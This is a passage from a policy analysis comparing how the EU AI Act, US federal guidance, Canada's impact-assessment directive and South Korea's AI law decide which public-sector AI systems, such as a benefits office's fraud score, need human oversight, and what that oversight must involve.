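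One could still defend the distinction, because a handler who reads the full report can reach a decision independently of the summary. A handler who receives a fraud flag can't undo the system's selection of that applicant, and a legal chatbot supplies the reasoning that the handler was supposed to provide. A workable principle may be that a human check counts only if it gives the official everything they would have had without the machine. But the Commission doesn't state that principle, and applying it would require handlers to read the reports that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

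Once a system is exempt, the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, no longer apply to its provider or to the authority that uses it. The exemption for summaries depends on handlers opening the reports, but the high-risk rules then don't require anyone to do so. If handlers stop after a few months, the provider's classification becomes wrong even though the software hasn't changed. The office might then count as having changed the system's intended purpose, and so become its provider, but someone would first have to notice that handlers had stopped opening the reports.

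The final version would be better if it dropped the summary example or limited it to tools that link every statement to the passage it comes from and keep the parts of the report that matter to the decision in front of the handler, though even these limits would only make checking easier.

### Providers classify their own systems

The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider has an incentive to find the system exempt, since an exempt system is cheaper to build and easier to sell. If the benefits office developed the tool itself, it would be deciding whether its own software needs oversight.

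Under the Act, a provider that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk must document that assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. The assessment must state the system's intended purpose, why the use falls under Annex III, which filter condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, can ask for the assessment at any time. It can also examine the system, order corrections, and penalize a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

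The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this duty, which the European Union called "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but removed two entries from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. A journalist could therefore learn that a vendor claims its tool performs a "preparatory task", but would have to persuade the regulator to obtain and release the vendor's reasoning.

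The database also would not show which offices use the tool. *Article 49*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires public authorities to register their use of the *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, but not their use of exempt systems. The European Commission only encourages authorities to look up a product's exemption before they buy it.

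In policing, migration and border control, these registrations go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entry for an exempt system doesn't include the condition that the provider relies on, so a regulator has to request the assessment to find out.

Self-assessment is defensible for the many translation and filing tools that nobody would want a regulator to review one by one. The profiling exception also removes many of the dangerous cases from the provider's discretion. Self-assessment is weakest for tools like the medical summary, where the classification depends on how officials behave after the sale and the public register gives little reason to suspect a problem.

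### Uses that the list leaves out

Annex III is exhaustive. However harmful a system may be, it isn't high-risk under this route unless its purpose matches a listed use.

Lawmakers know of at least one gap in the high-risk class. In recital 9 of the Omnibus, the European Union gives biased risk scores for public permits and licences as an example of bias in systems outside that class, and warns that they "can restrict rights" and keep certain groups away from public services. It responded by letting providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article that allows this explicitly does not require them to look for bias.

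Because the list is closed, a small authority can read it and tell whether the rules apply to its systems, which would be harder if the law covered all "significant" decisions. The Commission must review the list every year and may add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. New uses must fall within the eight existing areas and present a comparable risk. The Commission can also remove uses and change the conditions of the filter.

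The exclusion of tax remission, in which the state forgives some or all of a tax debt, is more awkward. The European Commission says remission falls outside point 5(a) because it isn't a benefit or service as such, "even if it may provide financial support for beneficiaries".

Two families who each need €200 a month for childcare might get it in different ways, one as an allowance and the other as a tax reduction. If an AI system wrongly refuses the money, both families lose €200, but under the Commission's position only the first has been refused by a high-risk system. That position is a reasonable reading of the words "benefits and services", and a family that owes tax will often be better off than one that lives on minimum income support. But it is hard to defend as policy, because a government could change the classification of its software by changing how it pays support.

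### Would Robodebt have been high-risk?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which inferred debts by averaging people's annual income, is a good test of the definition of AI because it did a lot of damage using simple technology.

The debt-recovery system would meet nearly every part of the test. Its purpose was to reclaim public benefits, which point 5(a) lists. The filter wouldn't exempt it, because the software calculated the alleged debt, and that amount stood if the person didn't respond. It arguably also profiled people, since it processed their income data to check whether their economic situation matched what they had told the agency.

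The first question is whether the software is an AI system. It probably would not be, because people had written the averaging formula in full, so the other four questions wouldn't arise.

The opposing argument is that hand-written rules can't be enough to exclude software from the Act. The Omnibus added an annex listing types of AI system, and one entry covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", many of which use rules written by hand. But the annex only records what kinds of AI certification bodies are competent to assess. The entry covers *AI systems* based on these techniques, so software must already meet the Act's definition to fall under it. An expert system combines many encoded rules to reach a conclusion about a new case, whereas Robodebt applied the same calculation to everybody.

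It is unclear when a long list of rules becomes an expert system, and the European Commission leaves that question to separate guidelines on the definition of AI. A benefits office whose eligibility software contains several thousand interacting rules can't safely assume that the software falls outside the Act.

One defence of the definition is that the Act addresses problems specific to AI, such as models whose reasoning nobody can follow, whereas a lawyer can read a written formula and a court can strike it down. Robodebt weakens this argument, because the notices kept going out despite objections from government lawyers and tribunal members. A stronger defence is that EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions whether or not the software is AI, and that administrative law requires a legal basis for a debt in any case.

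An office could still take its fraud system out of the high-risk class by replacing the learned model with a crude points table. That might even help claimants if the table is public and they can challenge it, but they would lose the Act's guarantees of testing and human oversight. If the office kept the averaging formula that created the false debts but used a learned model to choose who receives a debt notice, the model would be high-risk because its purpose would be to help reclaim benefits. The formula would probably remain outside the Act.

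## How do other governments decide which systems need oversight?

Under the EU's test, a fraud score is high-risk even if an official carefully reviews every flag. The United States, Canada and South Korea use other tests, which can lead to different results for this kind of tool, where software selects a claim and a person decides it.

### The United States: "a principal basis"

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies operate. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), calls an AI system "high-impact" if an agency relies on what it produces as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, their safety, or their access to housing, credit, jobs and government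 services.

The memo binds only federal bodies, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS system, which a state agency ran. It probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging formula either, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Vought lists fifteen categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact. One covers public benefits and expressly includes detecting attempted fraud, so the benefits office's score is presumed high-impact. An official who disagrees must give written reasons to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must also publish a summary. Unlike Annex III, the list is open, so an agency can't exclude a risk score for public permits from the high-impact class merely because it isn't listed.

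Vought writes that a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", which sounds like the European Commission's position. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process without being high-impact if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision.

Vought's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and the output need only be *a* principal basis for either, so it can share that role with other evidence. Suppose a score flags a claim, and a handler investigates, finds a forged payslip and refuses it. The agency could fairly argue that it based the refusal on the payslip and that the score only brought the file to the handler's attention. But if the agency held the payment during the investigation because of the score, the definition should apply to that hold.

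The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, has examined in detail how the phrase applies to hiring. Its director, Kupor (2026), argues in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. The use is high-impact if officials in practice approve whatever the system produces, or if an official's written reasons for rejecting an applicant merely restate the machine's.

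Kupor's views cover only hiring, and although OPM consulted OMB, they aren't official OMB determinations. Kupor accepts tools that flag possible problems in a job applicant's file if an official checks each serious flag against the original documents. A conscientious handler at the benefits office would do the same. But Kupor also wants officials to be able to trace any score to adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers, which a handler often can't do with a fraud model trained on data. Kupor also accepts that delaying a job offer affects access to employment, so delaying a benefit presumably affects access to the benefit.

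As with the EU's exemption for medical summaries, the classification depends on whether handlers keep opening the original documents. If an agency predicts that they will, it avoids the high-impact duties to train them and monitor the system. Kupor reduces this problem by telling agencies to check accuracy through sampling in some uses. Kupor also offers an optional model form in which the agency promises to look again if audits show that the review isn't working.

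Critics object to the test. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a tool can greatly influence an outcome and still not count as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it is often hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler says it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

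### What a US agency must do, and how it can avoid it

Agencies with high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. They must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and give users and the public a way to send feedback. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

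Vought requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm. An agency could satisfy that wording by having someone carefully review each refusal or by having a supervisor look at monthly totals.

A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Pilot projects are exempt if they are small and short, the Chief AI Officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. Vought's memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose benefits office ignored all seven practices would have to rely on another law.

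### What agencies reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the practices or stop using the system. Most published figures come from inventories compiled before that date. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories, or 12.3%. Over 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, though agencies may have had safeguards in place that they didn't report.

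Agencies first presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they weren't. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output wasn't a principal basis for a decision. For its inventory, the Biden administration had asked agencies about AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and it would be harder to argue that a fraud score doesn't fit that description.

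The share of high-impact uses varies so much between agencies that they are probably applying different standards. It was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the Department of Health and Human Services listed two uses out of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The department left out a planned tool to read essays from applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring", and didn't even list it as presumed high-impact. If a low first score could end an application, the score would seem to be the principal basis for the rejection.

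FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, which seems reasonable if staff use them for ordinary office work. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but the agency's own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Several departments published no update.

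One of them was the Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses and didn't publish its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and that the immigration enforcement agency relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Both agencies also deleted the safeguards they had previously listed for these tools. Pilots can be exempt, but it is doubtful that a system that has run for most of a year counts as a short trial.

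Few agencies have asked for waivers. One likely reason is that a waiver takes more work than deciding a system isn't high-impact. The Chief AI Officer has to justify a waiver with a risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. If the agency decides the system isn't high-impact, it doesn't have to follow any of the seven practices, and the officer doesn't have to renew the decision annually.

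A dispute at the Small Business Administration most closely resembles the benefits office's situation. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans and had left it out of its inventory. The agency's inspector general, its independent watchdog, believed the model was high-impact. The managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general has the better argument, since OMB's list names fraud detection and loans in the same entry. The agency has since agreed to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses.

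Even a correctly classified system needs staff to oversee it. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### Canada: cover almost everything, then score it

Canada's federal government asks roughly the question that Friedler prefers. Its rules cover any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* expressly includes cases where an officer makes the final decision. The benefits office therefore can't exempt its fraud score by arguing that a handler makes the final decision.

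A department then has to find out how strict the requirements are. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production, publish the results, and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover topics such as the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the possible impact on people.

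Each answer carries a number of points. The tool adds up the risk points and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum, which gives the raw score. It adds up the mitigation points separately. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool cuts the raw score by 15%. The result determines the impact level:

| Final score | Impact level | Who can make the final decision |
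|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 1 (little impact) | The system or a person |
| 26% to 50% | 2 (moderate) | The system or a person |
| 51% to 75% | 3 (high) | A person |
| 76% to 100% | 4 (very high) | A person |

Suppose the benefits office gets 58% of the risk points, an invented but plausible figure for a system that uses personal financial data about people with little money. That puts the fraud score at level 3, where a person must make the final decision. Now suppose the office has also consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias and set up an appeal process, and earns 85% of the mitigation points. The tool then reduces the risk score by 15%, from 58% to 49.3%, which is level 2. At that level the office could let the software refuse claims by itself.

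So the office can remove the requirement that a person decide by adding safeguards. Any raw score from 51% to 58% would drop a level. An appeal that takes three months is little help to a claimant who can't pay this month's rent, and the mitigation points come from the department's own account of what it has done. One could still argue that a well-tested system with a working appeal process needs less supervision of individual cases, but a better design would let good safeguards reduce other requirements and keep the human decision.

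Peer review gives some protection against answers that understate a system's effects. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that projects at levels 2, 3 and 4 all need it, so the fraud score would need an expert review with or without the deduction. The public can also read the published assessment, so a journalist or advocacy group may notice that an office has described a cut in someone's income as a minor effect.

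### South Korea: a list aimed at suppliers

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Like the EU, South Korea combines a list of areas with a risk test. The law firm Shin & Kim summarises the test as whether a system may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

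The list in the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes decisions by public institutions that affect the public, such as "qualification verification and determination". Checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit seems to fit that description well, and a fraud flag is part of that check. The government can add other areas by presidential decree.

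South Korea requires suppliers of high-impact AI to provide a way for people to intervene in and supervise the system, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Suppliers also need a plan to protect users, records of their safety measures, and a "meaningful explanation" of the system's results and the main criteria behind them. They must make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to carry out the assessment.

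The reviewed fraud flag might still escape the Act's oversight duties for two reasons. The first is that, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, the duties fall on those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services that use it. The firm's translation calls the second group "deployers", although the EU's definition of that term includes organisations that only use a system. A software company that sells the fraud score to the benefits office would clearly be a supplier, but the office itself might not be if it uses the score only internally. The product would then come with a supervision mechanism, but it is less certain that the Act would require the office to use it.

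The other reason is that the category may be narrower than the list suggests. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* describes high-impact systems as including "fully automated technologies" in sensitive areas. If the science ministry treats full automation as a condition, adding a human reviewer would take a system out of the category, the result the European Commission rejected. Neither the word "including" nor the statutory list requires that reading, but officials have considerable room to choose. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, which analyzed the draft decree of September 2025, found the definition still unclear and the decision largely left to the ministry.

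The South Korean government has also announced a grace period (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*), so disputes that would settle these points may be slow to arise.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada have signed it. The treaty binds only those signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

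The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. States must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must require oversight suited to the context and the risk. But the convention contains no list of uses, no scoring system and no equivalent of "a principal basis". A state could adopt the Canadian questionnaire or the American presumption and claim that it complies. Whether the benefits office's system needed oversight would depend on national law.

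### What happens to a fraud flag that an official reviews

| | Is the reviewed flag covered? | Who classifies the system | Main paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if the score comes from an AI system | The provider | The provider's technical documentation and registration, plus the office's own duties |
| United States | Presumably, but the agency can rebut the presumption | The agency that uses it | Written reasons to rebut it, or records of seven practices |
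| Canada | Yes, at a level that depends on the score | The department that uses it | 106 questions, published results and, from level 2, peer review |
| South Korea | Probably, unless the ministry requires full automation | The supplier, with guidance from the ministry | The supplier's safety records, explanation and user protection plan |

Canada's method is the most reliable way to bring software that flags files under oversight. It depends on whether the software supports a decision, which an outsider can check by looking at the office's procedure. The American test depends on what the handler does with the file, and the agency knows far more about that than anyone who might want to challenge it.

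The Canadian approach requires more work for harmless tools. A department that wants software to pull an applicant's age from a form may have to answer the same 106 questions as one that scores people for fraud, if the age feeds into a decision. The EU avoids much of that work by exempting narrow tasks. The provider also classifies the product once, so fifty benefits offices that buy it don't each have to repeat the analysis. The American agency has to examine its own use of the tool, which takes a lot of work but can reveal local problems that a vendor would never see, such as an office that suspends every flagged claim on the day the flag appears.

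No method removes discretion entirely. In Canada, officials use it when they answer the assessment's questions, such as how serious and how reversible a wrongful suspension would be. But the assessment is published, so readers can disagree with a particular answer. In the US inventories, the public explanation for taking a system out of the high-impact class is sometimes two sentences long and sometimes missing.

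## What must human oversight consist of under the AI Act?

If a fraud score counts as high-risk in the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what its provider must do to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out what the benefits office must do. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed both articles without changing their wording. They also changed related rules on staff training, impact assessments and official guidance.

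### Effective, aimed at the remaining risks, and proportionate

The opening paragraph of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools, so testing it thoroughly before launch isn't enough.

The Act doesn't define "effectively". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, offers a definition in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that measure, oversight would fail if claimants got no fairer decisions, however many controls the screen had. But the paper expressly gives no legal interpretation, and Article 14 requires less of providers, who must only ensure that people are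 *able* to oversee the system effectively. A provider can meet that standard even if an office's handlers later confirm every flag without opening the file.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For instance, a provider might find that its score flags too many self-employed people because their income varies from month to month. The provider should first improve the data and the model. If the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear, the oversight should target it, perhaps by having handlers compare a self-employed applicant's income over a whole year, rather than just telling them to "review all flags carefully".

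The EDPS warns providers against releasing a weak system and counting on people to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM relied on oncologists to notice bad recommendations, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so.

The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a vendor that has sold software to public authorities for years could reasonably be expected to foresee that a manager with a growing backlog might tell staff to refuse every case that scores above 90.

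Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Software that suspends payments by itself needs more supervision than software that only suggests which files to read first. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a monitored system that acts by itself could in principle comply. Data protection law may restrict its decisions, however.

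AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further in its guide to Article 14. It advises that a person should usually validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high, because the harm may be hard to undo. In its example, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official validates each amount. The guide isn't binding, but its advice seems right for benefit decisions.

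### The five abilities on a case handler's screen

The fourth paragraph lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a handler opens a housing support claim with a fraud score of 81 out of 100, and the office flags claims that score above 70.

First, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A panel next to the score could show that the model was trained on claims made between 2021 and 2024 and is less accurate for self-employed applicants. For monitoring, somebody also needs a chart of the weekly totals, because some problems are hard to see in individual files. If a redesigned application form causes a field to be left blank, the share of flagged claims might jump from 10% to 19% in a week, and a handler who opens one file at a time may not notice. In its aid example, AESIA wants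 the responsible officials to see how accurate the predictions turned out to be and how consistently the system treats similar families.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from the German engineering association VDE, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, but the article mentions only awareness. This wording is weak enough that a permanent banner reading "Scores can be wrong" might satisfy it. Telling the handler that 40 of the last 100 flags were unfounded would be more useful.

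AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. In the aid example, it might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official would have to mark the error and enter the right range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could turn into a real one. The EDPS describes a similar technique used during live X-ray screening. Software called Threat Image Projection shows staff fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells them whether they caught each one.

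A benefits office could plant fictional claims among the real ones to test its handlers safely during live work. If a handler wrongly refuses a fictional claim, nobody goes without money. Putting a false flag on a real claim would be unacceptable, however much the handler learned from it.

The overseer must then be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 81 may mean only that the claim ranks as more suspicious than one that scores 60. It doesn't mean an 81% chance of fraud unless the provider has calibrated the score that way. The screen should show what the score means and what raised it, such as two changes of address in six months and a bank account that also appears on another claim. AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For this claim, the screen might show that the score would have been 66 with one change of address.

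The EDPS wants systems to give a rationale and a confidence score, but warns that a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong output more. A handler might treat the shared bank account as proof of fraud when the two claimants are just a married couple.

The power to decide against the system covers several different actions. The overseer must be able to leave the system unused in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. On the handler's screen, this could mean:

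- assessing the claim without looking at the score
- paying the claim although the flag is still there
- removing the flag, so that it doesn't follow the claimant to the next application
- releasing a payment that the system has already put on hold

A system that offers only a "pay anyway" button would leave the flag in the claimant's record. If handlers can confirm a flag with one click but need a written justification and a supervisor's signature to remove it, they will probably override flags less often than they should. AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person decided, which would let the office see how often the two differ.

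Lastly, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Safety depends on what happens to people when the system stops, which is fairly obvious for an insulin pump, another of AESIA's examples, but less so for a fraud score. If the office switches off the scoring and leaves every new claim in a queue marked "not yet checked", claimants stop receiving money even though the software has stopped safely. It would be safer to send new claims through the ordinary manual procedure. AESIA recommends a continuity plan alongside the off switch, so that the process the system supports can carry on.

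The five abilities can be split among several people. The handler has to interpret and override individual scores, while a team leader could watch the weekly totals and have the authority to switch off the system. But the office has to make sure that the handler who first notices a problem can reach whoever has that authority.

### What the provider supplies and what the office must do

The provider chooses the oversight measures before it sells the system or puts it into service. It can build them in where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The explanation panel and the override button are built in, but a limit on how many flags one handler reviews in a day can only be specified for the deployer to carry out. According to VDE, the provider explains the measures in the instructions for use and assesses them in the technical documentation.

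The office must follow those instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms, but a Polish example described by the EDPS helps explain why lawmakers listed them all.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An office like that would probably breach Article 26 even if the provider's override button worked perfectly, because its advisers lacked training and support. Where managers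 prohibited overrides, advisers also lacked real authority.

The Omnibus weakened the general rule on staff training in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level. Lawmakers thought the original duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the *necessary* competence and training, so the office can't rely on Article 4 to excuse a handler who misunderstands the score.

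The office has several other duties that support oversight. It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell claimants that it uses the system on them, and tell its workers before it introduces a high-risk system into their workplace. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. So an office that discovers its score wrongly flags far more women than men may have to switch it off, and can't merely ask handlers to be more careful with women's files.

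The office must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months would often be too short for a benefits office, because people may need to contest debts from years earlier, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An office that may reclaim a benefit three years after paying it should keep the logs for at least three years. The word "appropriate" arguably requires this already, unless data protection law sets a limit.

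The division of labour has a weakness. The provider specifies the measures without knowing how many handlers the office will employ, and the office knows its staff but is free to organise them as it likes. The office is bound to a review time, such as 20 minutes per flag, only if the instructions require one. Providers have a commercial reason to leave it out, since a product that needs less supervision is cheaper to run. The main restraint is that a provider that specifies too little may fail Article 14, because people then can't oversee its system effectively.

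### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone, for example by comparing a face on camera footage with a database of faces. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers for fraud flags or require anyone to confirm a flag before the organisation acts on it.

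The word "separately" probably rules out two officers who look at one screen together. It is less clear whether it also rules out a second officer who checks the first one's conclusion. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from reviewers who work in parallel without knowing each other's answer, and notes that the parallel method keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. Parallel review seems closer to what "separately" means. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on oversight, has sections on keeping the reviewers independent and on technical measures that block matches nobody has reviewed.

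The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception has to come from the law, so a police force can't decide by itself that a second reviewer takes too long. But the exception is available to the authorities most likely to use the technology, and it can cover decisions as serious as an arrest or a refusal at the border. A football stadium that lawfully used such a system to spot banned fans would need two reviewers, while police who arrest someone because of a match might need only one.

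The best argument for the exception is speed. If a camera at a station identifies a dangerous fugitive, the person may be gone before a second officer can check the match. This argument is weak when police search recorded footage, since a few more minutes will rarely matter.

The Act has other safeguards for recorded footage. In a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender, police must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. They also can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so they need some evidence besides the match. That requirement may protect an innocent person better than having a second person check the same blurred image.

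### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, a public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, but it exempts systems for critical infrastructure. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that public administrations in many member states rarely carry out assessments in advance.

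The benefits office would have to describe how it will use its fraud score, for how long and how often, which groups the score is likely to affect, and what specific harm those groups risk. It would also need a plan for what to do if the harm occurs, including a complaint procedure. The assessment must also contain "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", in line with the provider's instructions. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the full list from the amended Act.

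"A case handler reviews every flagged application" counts as a description of oversight. A regulator would learn much more if the office also stated how many handlers it has, how long they get for each file, who can release a held payment, and what happens when half the team is on holiday. The article doesn't clearly require these details, nor does it require evidence that the oversight works.

The office must send its results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval to start. It must update the assessment if it considers that something has changed. If the office cuts its review team from six handlers to three, a detailed description becomes obviously out of date, but the one-sentence version is still true.

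In similar cases, an office may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already carried out. This saves work, but a provider can't describe the staff of an office it has never seen, so offices should be most cautious about reusing the part on oversight.

The Omnibus also lets an office meet some of the requirements by referring to its data protection impact assessment or copying parts of it. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the fundamental rights assessment but fears that cross-references could narrow it to data protection risks. A score can leave a disabled claimant without money for six weeks even if the database behind it is lawful, accurate and secure. The Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire for these assessments, and their usefulness will depend largely on whether it covers such effects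 and the details of oversight.

### Guidance and standards so far

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help providers determine whether a system is high-risk, but they don't explain how to comply if it is. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on the obligations is to follow. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions that the Commission's future guidelines must cover. This was sensible, because a small municipality is less likely to have lawyers who can work out what "necessary support" means. The Commission must also pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, as the original Act already required.

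The draft European standard is more technical. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ended on 7 October. In February, VDE still expected one standard to cover logging, transparency and oversight, but oversight now has its own part. The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has sections on how quickly people must be able to react, overloaded reviewers, and testing for automation bias. It treats "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as separate functions.

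The first category may cause disagreement. AESIA doesn't particularly recommend review after the fact for high-risk systems, and if a fraud score were reviewed only retrospectively, some claimants would lose money before anyone checked it. For a benefits office, retrospective review would make more sense as an addition to the handler's check than as a replacement. The final standard would matter more than AESIA's guide, because systems that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act's requirements it covers.

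Even a good standard will leave much for the office to work out, because DIN describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Those organisations include an office that builds its own score. If an office buys a score, the standard will affect it mostly through the vendor's product and instructions.

The EDPS pays more attention to the office where the overseer works. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the actual power to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three reasonably well. Neither mentions intentions, and a rule ordering officials to care would be hard to enforce. But an office influences its staff's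 intentions through the targets it sets. If it judges handlers by how much money they save, even a competent handler with full authority has a reason to leave a doubtful flag in place.

### How much oversight is enough?

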